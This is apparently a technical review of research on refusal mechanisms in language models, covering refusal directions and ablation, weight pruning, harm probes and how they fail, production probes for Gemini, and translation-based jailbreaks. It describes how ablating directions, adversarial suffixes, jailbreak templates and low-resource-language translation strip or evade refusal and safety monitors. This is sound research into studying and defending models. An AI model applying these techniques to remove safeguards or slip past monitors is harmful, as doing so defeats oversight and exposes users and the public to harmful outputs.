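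A hypothetical model has activations with three entries. The direction $u$ is $(1, 0, 0)$, the direction $v$ is $(0, 1, 0)$, and the third entry stands for everything else. A harmful request produces the activation $(4, 1, 10)$. The next layer adds $\max(0, a - 1)$ to the second entry, where $a$ is the first entry. The model refuses if the second entry then exceeds 2. Ablation applies both before and after this layer.

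| Ablated | Before the layer | Added to the second entry | Final activation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 1, 10) | 3 | (4, 4, 10) | refuses |
| $u$ | (0, 1, 10) | 0 | (0, 1, 10) | answers |
| $v$ | (4, 0, 10) | 3, then removed | (4, 0, 10) | answers |
| Both | (0, 0, 10) | 0 | (0, 0, 10) | answers |

Ablating $v$ lowers the final second entry from 4 to 0 when $u$ is present, but by only 1 when $u$ has been removed. Removing $u$ therefore cuts the effect of ablating $v$ by three quarters, even though the cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$ is zero. It also lowers the cosine similarity between the final activation and $v$ from 0.35 to 0.10. Refusal counts alone would not show that $u$ works entirely through $v$.

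Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can still affect each other in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, then tracked both at the last token of 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if, at every layer $l$ under study,

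$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation with $v$ ablated throughout the model. The toy directions fail because ablating $u$ changes the final cosine with $v$.

The team penalised violations of this condition during the search, which yielded several refusal directions nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. The directions found later were weaker but still worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together made more harmful requests succeed, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that refusal in these models has more than one causal component.

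But the search enforced independence only at the last token, so the directions could still interact at other positions. The team also generated the target answers and refusals with the difference-in-means direction, so every new direction learned to produce the same kinds of reply. This limits what the experiment can show about behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

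The wording of a prompt can affect these directions too. The team optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The optimisation also rewarded replies that opened agreeably, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of that success.

### Different kinds of refusal with similar effects

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that its 11 directions had similar effects, but this result depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model. At the highest strength, each direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse roughly 90% or more of both harmful and benign prompts. A model that refuses almost everything looks the same regardless of which direction caused it, so steering this strongly can hide differences between the directions.

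The directions were easier to tell apart at a lower strength. At a strength of 60 instead of 100, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of benign prompts, while the one for hate speech made it refuse all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the near-identical results describe the high-strength limit. Some directions may need a higher strength to have the same effect.

The reasons given in the refusals differed more clearly. One direction came from requests that treat the model as a person. When Gemma was steered along it, every refusal cited the model's own limitations, even though the test prompts were harmful. When Gemma was steered along the direction for help with crimes, 88% of refusals cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason for both directions.

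*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared refusals based on a lack of knowledge with refusals based on safety. Adding the direction for either type generally made models refuse more, most strongly in Llama, but the stated reasons differed between the two directions.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. When steered with the component for harmful content, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish because learning a language is "potentially dangerous". When steered with the component for questions about the model itself, it replied that a language model can't personally learn. The two components caused refusals on only 8 and 7 of 50 benign questions, respectively.

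Shared features could explain how different directions produce similar refusal rates. The 11-direction study used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. At Gemma's layer 20, it listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal. Any two lists shared at least 767 features, so the directions may combine largely the same features in different proportions. But the study compared most kinds of refusal with the same pool of benign prompts, which would itself make the lists more alike.

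Ablation separated the kinds of refusal better than steering did. Ablating one safety direction, built from a curated set of prompts, removed 96% of Gemma's refusals on content-policy grounds but only 25% of those due to the model's limitations or an unclear request.

These results, however, depend heavily on the prompts used to compute each direction. A second direction computed from the same safety dataset removed only 2% of all the refusals tested. In Qwen 7B, five random draws of prompts, using the same method, gave directions that removed between 17% and 64%. A failed ablation may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the direction rather than a different refusal mechanism.

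The evidence for selective removal in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* is also uneven, because only removing the harmful-content component had a clear effect. This raised the compliance score on harmful prompts by 0.85 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the other component raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.20, but the interval, −0.15 to 0.55, includes zero.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

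A direction describes activations, which change with every prompt. The weights stay fixed, so researchers can delete some of them to test which parts of the model a behaviour relies on. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

They first disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. Using the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when a model finds an answer unlikely, they scored every weight $W_{ij}$:

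$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by approximately $-I(W_{ij})$. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of −0.1. Deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less likely, so weights with strongly negative scores are the candidates for deletion.

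Many of those weights might also support ordinary writing, so the researchers scored the weights again on 412 harmless Alpaca examples. This time they ignored the sign of each score, because a large effect in either direction could matter. They then deleted the top weights for harmful answers, except those that also ranked highly on the harmless examples.

The pruning removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. The table shows scores on held-out harmful requests before and after pruning, from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a specific, compliant one.

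| Form of the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated (average includes English) | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.017 |
| Translated, with a roleplay instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Encoded in Base64 | could not decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |

Part of this drop comes from extra refusals. After pruning, for example, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the models again with refusal disabled and the start of a harmful answer already written. Llama's score still fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so pruning had damaged its ability to produce harmful answers too. But much of that ability remained, and the pruned 32B Qwen model still scored 0.46.

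Weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced answers about hate speech and physical harm. The researchers had first removed examples that belonged to both the training and test categories.

Three controls help rule out simpler explanations. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less than deleting the top-ranked ones. Deleting weights chosen for factual knowledge reduced both factual accuracy and harmful answers. The method therefore doesn't cleanly isolate every ability, which makes the result for harmful answers more informative.

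Safety training seems to make harmful answers easier to isolate. Pruning cut harmful answers by 92% in the chat version of Llama and by 48% in the version without chat training, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points. In OLMo-3 7B, most of the separation beyond refusal appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others.

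### Whether pruned models still recognise harm

Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. The models often refused even to discuss the requests, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply.

| Measure | Llama before → after | Qwen 14B before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
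| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models kept much more of their ability to recognize harmful requests than of their ability to answer them, but recognition also got worse. Llama scored perfectly on harmful requests partly because it was more likely to label anything harmful. The test also measured only the models' written output, not their internal states.

The results show that the deleted weights were necessary for the models' usual level of harmful answering. They don't show that those weights are sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses. A harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and the ability to follow a request. The weights were necessary only in the models as trained, since fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of the behaviour.

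Different weights don't guarantee separate effects either. Among the sets of weights for answering, refusing, explaining and detecting harm, any two sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights (the Jaccard index). Yet deleting the explanation weights in Qwen 14B raised its harmful-answer score from 0.17 to 0.51 when the researchers supplied the start of the reply.

Conversely, two methods for removing refusal from Llama had similar effects on behaviour, but the sets of weights they selected overlapped by only 0.02%. That figure may exaggerate the difference, because one set was about 2,600 times larger than the other. If the figure is a Jaccard index, its highest possible value would be about 0.04%, so roughly half of the smaller set would lie inside the larger one.

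### When two shift axes count as different

Each sense of "distinct" sets a different test for whether, say, translation and encoding are different shift axes inside a model.

| Sense | Result that would make the axes different | What could produce a misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | They change the contrast between harmful and harmless requests in different directions | Different tokens move activations apart even when harm plays no part |
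| Causal | Reversing one axis's internal change restores refusal on that axis only | A poorly estimated direction may fail to restore refusal on the other axis |
| Behavioural | The model replies differently, such as with nonsense on one axis and a harmful answer on the other | Refusal rates near 0% or 100% hide differences |
| Weight-based | Deleting a set of weights stops jailbreaks on one axis only | Weights that both axes need for writing answers can hide differences elsewhere |

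The pruning results suggest that translated and encoded jailbreaks rely on some of the same weights in the two Qwen models. But the researchers chose those weights for their role in producing harmful answers, which every successful jailbreak involves. Translation and encoding could still have different effects on harm recognition, even if the models then use the same weights to write the answer.

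The causal test is the most useful one for repairing a model. If restoring one direction brings back refusals on both axes without making the model refuse more of the matched harmless requests, the same repair can serve both, even if the two axes change the activations in nearly perpendicular directions overall. If restoring that direction works on only one axis, the other needs a better estimate of the direction or a different repair.

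## What a probe shows when it is read on a new kind of input

To test whether one repair works for both translated and encoded requests, researchers need to measure whether the model still recognises harm in them. They usually fit a probe on plain English requests, freeze it and run it on the translated or encoded ones. If the probe still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, they conclude that the model still recognises harm.

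That conclusion depends on four premises:

- On plain requests, the probe reads harm and not some other difference between the two training sets.
- The probe has not seen the test requests before, in any form.
- After the change, harmful and harmless requests still differ only in harm.
- The separation also holds for the harmful requests that the model goes on to answer.

Researchers also take a probe's failure as a sign that the model no longer recognises harm. This assumes the probe would have detected the recognition if it were still there.

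Many of the results below are AUC values (short for area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", so a probe can rank changed requests well and still misclassify most of them.

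### What probes learn from plain requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections.

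The researchers then tested the probes on three other collections and reported that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. In their detailed results, it fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows some of these accuracies converted into the share of requests that the probe labelled harmful.

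| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The probes labelled most requests in every collection as harmless. A badly chosen cut-off could cause that even if the probes scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones. But the last probe flagged harmless Dolly requests about ten times as often as harmful HarmBench requests, so it probably ranked requests badly too.

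To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that counted only words and short word sequences. Within the original collections, it reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Probes on the models' first layer, before most of the processing, reached 94% to 98%. Telling these collections apart therefore takes very little understanding of harm.

The researchers next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the rewrites, most of the false alarms disappeared. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, the rate fell from 79% to 4%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in these datasets tend to be phrased.

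They had also learned trigger words. On XSTest's innocent but alarming questions, the false-alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

These experiments show that the probes relied heavily on wording, but their training data did little to prevent this. A probe can learn to ignore alarming words only if some of its harmless training examples contain them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) therefore trained probes on XSTest itself, where safe and unsafe prompts share vocabulary. He tested each probe on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on.

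In four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they were evidently detecting more than the wording. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes reached only 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts there, but also 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful, so they were still partly detecting the appearance of harm.

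### Item leakage

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a probe that seemed to work on encoded text. The researchers computed a harm direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, all unencoded, then used it to score encoded versions of the same requests. In all four models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the direction separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones almost without error.

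Every test request was an encoded copy of a training request, a problem called item leakage. If a model can decode the text, the activation for the encoded copy lies near the activation for the plain original. A probe that has memorised which originals were harmful will then classify the copies correctly, even if it has learned nothing general about harm.

When the researchers kept the test requests out of the probe's training data, the score fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. Every model scored lower on this test than on unseen plain requests. With training sets of the same size, probes that had already seen a request scored 0.19 to 0.38 higher. The researchers withdrew the original result.

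A difference in means leaks in this way because each training request is part of the average. Suppose there are $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless training requests, and measure each activation $x_i$ from the overall average. A harmful request then contributes $x_i/n$ to the direction, so its own score includes the term

$$\frac{x_i^{\top}x_i}{n} = \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{n}$$

This term is always positive for a harmful training request and always negative for a harmless one. Every training request therefore moves its own score towards the correct side, whatever the direction represents.

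Scoring a probe on its own training requests can greatly inflate its AUC. If the labels are random and the activations follow a normal distribution, the AUC on the training requests is roughly $\Phi(\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, PR is the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) and $n$ is the number of requests per class. With a participation ratio of 33 and 100 requests per class, the AUC would be about 0.72 on the training requests and 0.5 on new ones.

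The researchers had run a permutation test, which compares the probe's result on the real labels with its results on shuffled ones. The probe passed on 14 of 15 encodings. The test can rule out a chance match between scores and labels, but not leakage. The probe had learned the real labels of these particular requests, so its scores fitted those labels far better than shuffled ones.

A stricter test would refit the probe on each set of shuffled labels and score the encoded copies against those same labels. If there were a leak, the probe would score well even on these meaningless labels, as in the calculation above.

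As a second safeguard, the team ran the probe on encodings that the models could not read, where any apparent signal must come from something other than the decoded content. They set a floor two standard deviations above the average score on those encodings. Only two encodings passed, but this check did not detect the leakage either. When the model cannot read the text, the encoded copy's activation is not close to the original's, so there is little leakage. The floor therefore did not account for the stronger leakage in the encodings it was used to test.

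Based on the corrected scores, encoding may weaken the representation of harm. The researchers don't claim that it does, because they had only 100 requests per class and ran no causal test.

### Length and other cues that survive a change

In the same dataset, the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Character length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.654. The researchers note that their encodings preserve the order of lengths, so a probe could use the same cue on encoded text. The lowest corrected probe score, 0.618, is below the 0.654 from length alone. Matching the requests by length changed the refusal results by at most 0.024, so the confound matters mainly for the probe.

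Length is more useful on some datasets than on others. Tsatsos found that length gave an AUC of only 0.508 on XSTest. A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without a length baseline from the same requests.

If only the harmful requests are changed, a probe can also use the change as a cue. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B to score how harmful a prompt is. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, its AUC was 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how evenly a prompt uses different characters, which requires no language model, reached at least 0.997.

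When both classes were encoded, the attention score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 for all three encodings. The earlier success had come from detecting encoded text. The drop does not show that the model had stopped recognising harm, since it may not have been able to read the encodings.

### Why a failed probe does not prove lost recognition

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to text in five ciphers that the model couldn't interpret. The probe's AUC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to handle the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, reached an AUC of as much as 0.9885, close to its 0.999 on plain text.

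The probe failed at first because the model had not decoded the request and so could not assess it. A direction fitted on plain text could still work once the model decoded the input. It is therefore essential to test whether the model can read the input, because otherwise a failure to decode looks the same as a failure to recognise harm.

A probe can also miss information that the model has. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether requests were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of requests correctly, including those in HarmBench and AdvBench that the probes mostly missed. However, the question may have led the models to compute information that the original activations did not contain.

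*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) provides evidence that asking a model to classify a message changes the model's activations. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message and read the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the probe's average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. Asking it to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, raised the average by 3.6 points. Adding unrelated text made almost no difference.

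The probe may therefore have detected a state that the instruction produced. That's useful for a detector, but it doesn't show whether the model would form the same state when simply asked to carry out the request.

The type of classifier matters too. Luo and colleagues trained three kinds on the same attention data, and all had an AUC near 0.98 on the original prompts. On changed prompts, the two linear classifiers averaged 0.55 and 0.64, while one built from decision trees averaged 0.75. The model and prompts were the same for all three, so lost information cannot fully explain the lower scores.

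A probe's results can also depend on which activations it reads. For requests about chemical weapons, He and colleagues got better results from the outputs of the MLP blocks than from the residual stream in all three models they compared. Poor results from a probe on the residual stream may therefore be weak evidence about what information is available elsewhere in the network.

### Harm scores of jailbreaks that succeed

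A probe that separates changed requests well on average may still do poorly on the ones that matter most, those the model doesn't refuse. Most attempted jailbreaks fail, so a good average could come mainly from requests the model would refuse anyway.

Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain form and inside a jailbreak template. Llama 3.1 8B answered 5% of the harmful requests in plain form and 27% inside the templates. With the templates, the AUC of the team's harm score fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which would still count as good separation.

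Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, however, the 27 that succeeded tended to have lower harm scores than the 73 that failed. As a predictor of success, the score had an AUC of 0.220, far below the chance level of 0.5. Of the 27 successful jailbreaks, 23 scored below a cut-off that about 6% of harmless requests exceeded.

A harm score can thus stay high on average while being low for most of the jailbreaks that work. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and for Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, the ranking of successes and failures was close to chance. The Llama result is also based on only 27 successes, and an automated judge decided which replies were harmful. Even so, the result is a reason to report harm scores separately for answered and refused requests.

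### Where probes did generalise

David and Fomin used 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary conversations, and tested each probe on collections left out of its training data. The probes often transferred well. On Qwen3.5 9B, the average AUC was around 0.95 even without an added instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC for HarmBench was about 0.81 without the instruction and 0.91 with it.

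Two design differences probably explain much of the contrast with *False Sense of Security*. Each of the earlier probes was trained on a single harmful dataset, so its training could not separate harm from other features common to that dataset. The earlier study also measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, whereas David and Fomin measured how well their probes ranked malicious messages above benign ones. David and Fomin claim only that their probes separate malicious from benign messages on new datasets, not that the probes detect harm itself.

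A probe's cut-off score transfers to new kinds of input less well than its ranking of prompts. Tsatsos chose a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A probe can therefore appear to have stopped detecting harm when its scores have only shifted up or down.

Probes can also keep working after the model is changed. Tsatsos applied the probe from each of four base models to the developer's own chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's direction, so much of an activation can change without affecting the score.

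Harm probes may be fragile partly because harm is hard to separate from topic and wording. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes for a property with a definite right answer in each prompt, namely whether the model has mixed up which facts belong to which person or thing. Without retraining, the probes still detected these mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did, in all six models, when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information changed.

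### Probes built for deployed models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on commercial systems. The Google DeepMind team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was length. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and the way a probe combines scores across tokens can explain why. Suppose a probe averages the token scores and flags a prompt when the average is above zero. If a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 20 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear among 9,980 others that score −1, the average falls to −0.99 and the probe misses the request, even if the activations on the harmful part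 are unchanged.

Kramár and colleagues addressed this with a probe called MultiMax, which uses several learned directions and takes the highest-scoring token for each:

$$f(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^{\top}y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the processed activation of token $j$, and $v_h$ is one of $H$ learned directions. Extra harmless text no longer dilutes the score. In the example above, a single direction would give a score of 5 for both prompts.

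The best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probes were least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate further, although this estimate had a wide margin of error. The new methods only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

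He et al., several of whom work at Anthropic, found that probes relying on the highest-scoring tokens raise false alarms when a harmless scientific conversation contains a few sensitive terms. Requiring several stretches of text to support the same verdict raised the detection rate, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, by about 36% relative to earlier probes that score text as it arrives. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused errors.

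These results show that probes can be useful monitors. They are weaker evidence that a model recognizes harm, because a probe can work by detecting other cues, such as vocabulary. To find out whether a model represents a request as harmful, researchers have to rule those cues out.

### Controls for reading a probe on changed requests

Each control below removes one alternative explanation and leaves others in place.

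| Control | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every form of a test request out of the fit | Item leakage | Templates or phrasing shared by training and test requests |
| Pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same theme | Differences in topic | Differences in length and wording |
| Match the two classes by length | Length as a cue | Other features of the text |
| Change both classes in the same way | Detection of the change itself | Whether the model can read the result |
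| Run a text-only classifier on the same requests | Scores that wording alone can explain | Textual cues that the classifier is too simple to use |
| Set a floor with unreadable input | Signals that don't depend on decoded content | Item leakage on readable input |
| Intervene on the direction | Information that the model doesn't use | An effect on refusal that leaves the judgement of harm unchanged |

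A causal test for encoded requests could start with a direction fitted on plain text. Researchers would add this direction to the activations for unseen, readable encoded requests, or remove it, and then ask the model whether carrying out the request could cause harm. They would repeat the test with random directions of the same size to see how much any disturbance changes the answer, and with matched harmless requests to see whether the model simply starts calling everything harmful.

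Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task would suit this purpose better than counting refusals. If removing the direction changed the answer for harmful encoded requests from "Certainly" to "No", as it did for plain ones, the model would be using much the same representation of harm for both.

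## Translated requests

Translating a request changes nearly every token but keeps most of the meaning, so it tests how far refusal depends on English wording. Wang and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B answers most harmful requests in Yoruba, built the PolyRefuse dataset for this purpose. They took harmful English prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, then translated both into 13 other languages with Google Translate. Each of the 14 languages has 572 harmful test prompts.

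The team translated the models' replies back into English and used a safety classifier, WildGuard, to judge whether each model had complied. Llama complied with 2.3% of the harmful prompts in French and 3.5% in German, but with 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Gemma 2 9B complied less often in almost every language, but it complied with 56.6% of the Yoruba prompts. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and class Yoruba as misaligned.

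### Refusal directions carried from one language to another

For each language, the team discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. They then extracted a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using much the same method as Arditi and colleagues.

Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language and model tested. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction instead raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages, whatever their script or language family. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test only fell from 68.5 to 68.0 after the English direction was ablated, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the rise in compliance.

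Adding the English, German or Thai direction had the opposite effect, cutting compliance to nearly zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception, and adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance with Yoruba requests only from 58% to 28%. These tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless requests the steered models would refuse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions of different languages being roughly parallel, with cosine similarities that peak around layer 12 in Llama. The ablations show directly that these directions have a shared effect, which similar geometry alone doesn't guarantee.

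### Why translation still works as a jailbreak

Even if all languages share a refusal direction, a model will refuse a request only if the request's activation lies far enough along it. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, so harmful ones more often are not far enough along the direction to be refused. In their plots, the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones.

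They measured the separation with silhouette scores. For each prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b_i$ the average distance to the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that overlap. The table shows the scores at the layer that supplied the refusal direction, with the compliance rate on harmful prompts in brackets.

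| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 (1.9%) | 0.389 (9.6%) | 0.306 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.218 (3.5%) | 0.241 (13.5%) | 0.288 (1.4%) |
| Thai | 0.241 (10.0%) | 0.214 (21.0%) | 0.276 (4.5%) |
| Chinese | 0.227 (11.9%) | 0.196 (14.9%) | 0.283 (3.1%) |
| Yoruba | 0.317 (82.9%) | 0.288 (74.0%) | 0.230 (56.6%) |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba has the second-highest score in Llama and Qwen, even though both models answer most harmful requests in Yoruba. Llama refuses nearly all harmful requests in German, which has a much lower score.

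Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless one. The formula allows for this. Suppose the average distance in one language is 8 within a group and 10 to the other group, which gives a score of (10 − 8)/10 = 0.20. If the distances in a second language are 4 and 6, the groups are closer together, but the score rises to (6 − 4)/6 = 0.33. The score also doesn't measure where the clusters lie. If both have moved towards the harmless end of the refusal direction, the model may answer every request even if the two groups are well separated.

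The team also steered along a "jailbreak vector", the average activation of answered harmful prompts minus that of refused ones, in six languages other than English and Yoruba. Subtracting it from prompts the models had answered reduced compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%. This shows that the models can still refuse those prompts. It is little evidence about whether they recognize harm, since a vector built from answered and refused prompts contains the difference between answering and refusing.

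Wang and colleagues measured separation in the activations at the template tokens, which raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at these tokens mainly encode refusal, so poor separation there could reflect the model's failure to refuse rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "downstream" of the point where a model identifies harm.

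### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Low-resource languages have little text and few tools for training language models. Yoruba was the only clear example in PolyRefuse, so Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which makes the check weakest for Bashkir.

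The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that Qwen complied with in each language, before and after ablating a direction derived from one of four languages.

| Language of the prompts | No ablation | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
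| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

Belarusian behaves much like the safety-aligned languages, both as a source of directions and as a target. Ablating the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English, and it lowers compliance on Bashkir and Tajik prompts, to 72% and 85%.

### The normalised effect

To correct for different starting points, Ivanova divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

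$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$ are the compliance rates before and after ablation. A value of 1 means that the model now complies with everything, and 0 means no change. For the Belarusian and Bashkir directions, each tested on its own language, this gives

$$\Delta_{\text{Belarusian}} = \frac{0.955 - 0.247}{1 - 0.247} = 0.94, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Bashkir}} = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = -1.30$$

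Removing the Bashkir direction made Qwen comply less in Bashkir, although removing a refusal direction should make a model comply more. Removing the Tajik direction had exactly zero effect on compliance in Tajik.

The correction also reveals a large effect in Bashkir. Ablating the English direction raised compliance there by only 10 percentage points, compared with 75 in Belarusian, but compliance in Bashkir could have risen by at most 12 points. The normalised effect in Bashkir is 0.81.

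However, the measure becomes unstable near the ceiling. The same 15.7-point drop that gives −1.30 in Bashkir would give −0.21 in Belarusian, because the denominator is six times larger. A small denominator also magnifies sampling error. Ivanova's 95% interval for compliance in Tajik after ablating the Tajik direction is 89.9% to 94.1%, which corresponds to normalised effects from −0.26 to 0.26 even if the baseline is exact. Only the sign of a large effect is informative for languages this close to the ceiling.

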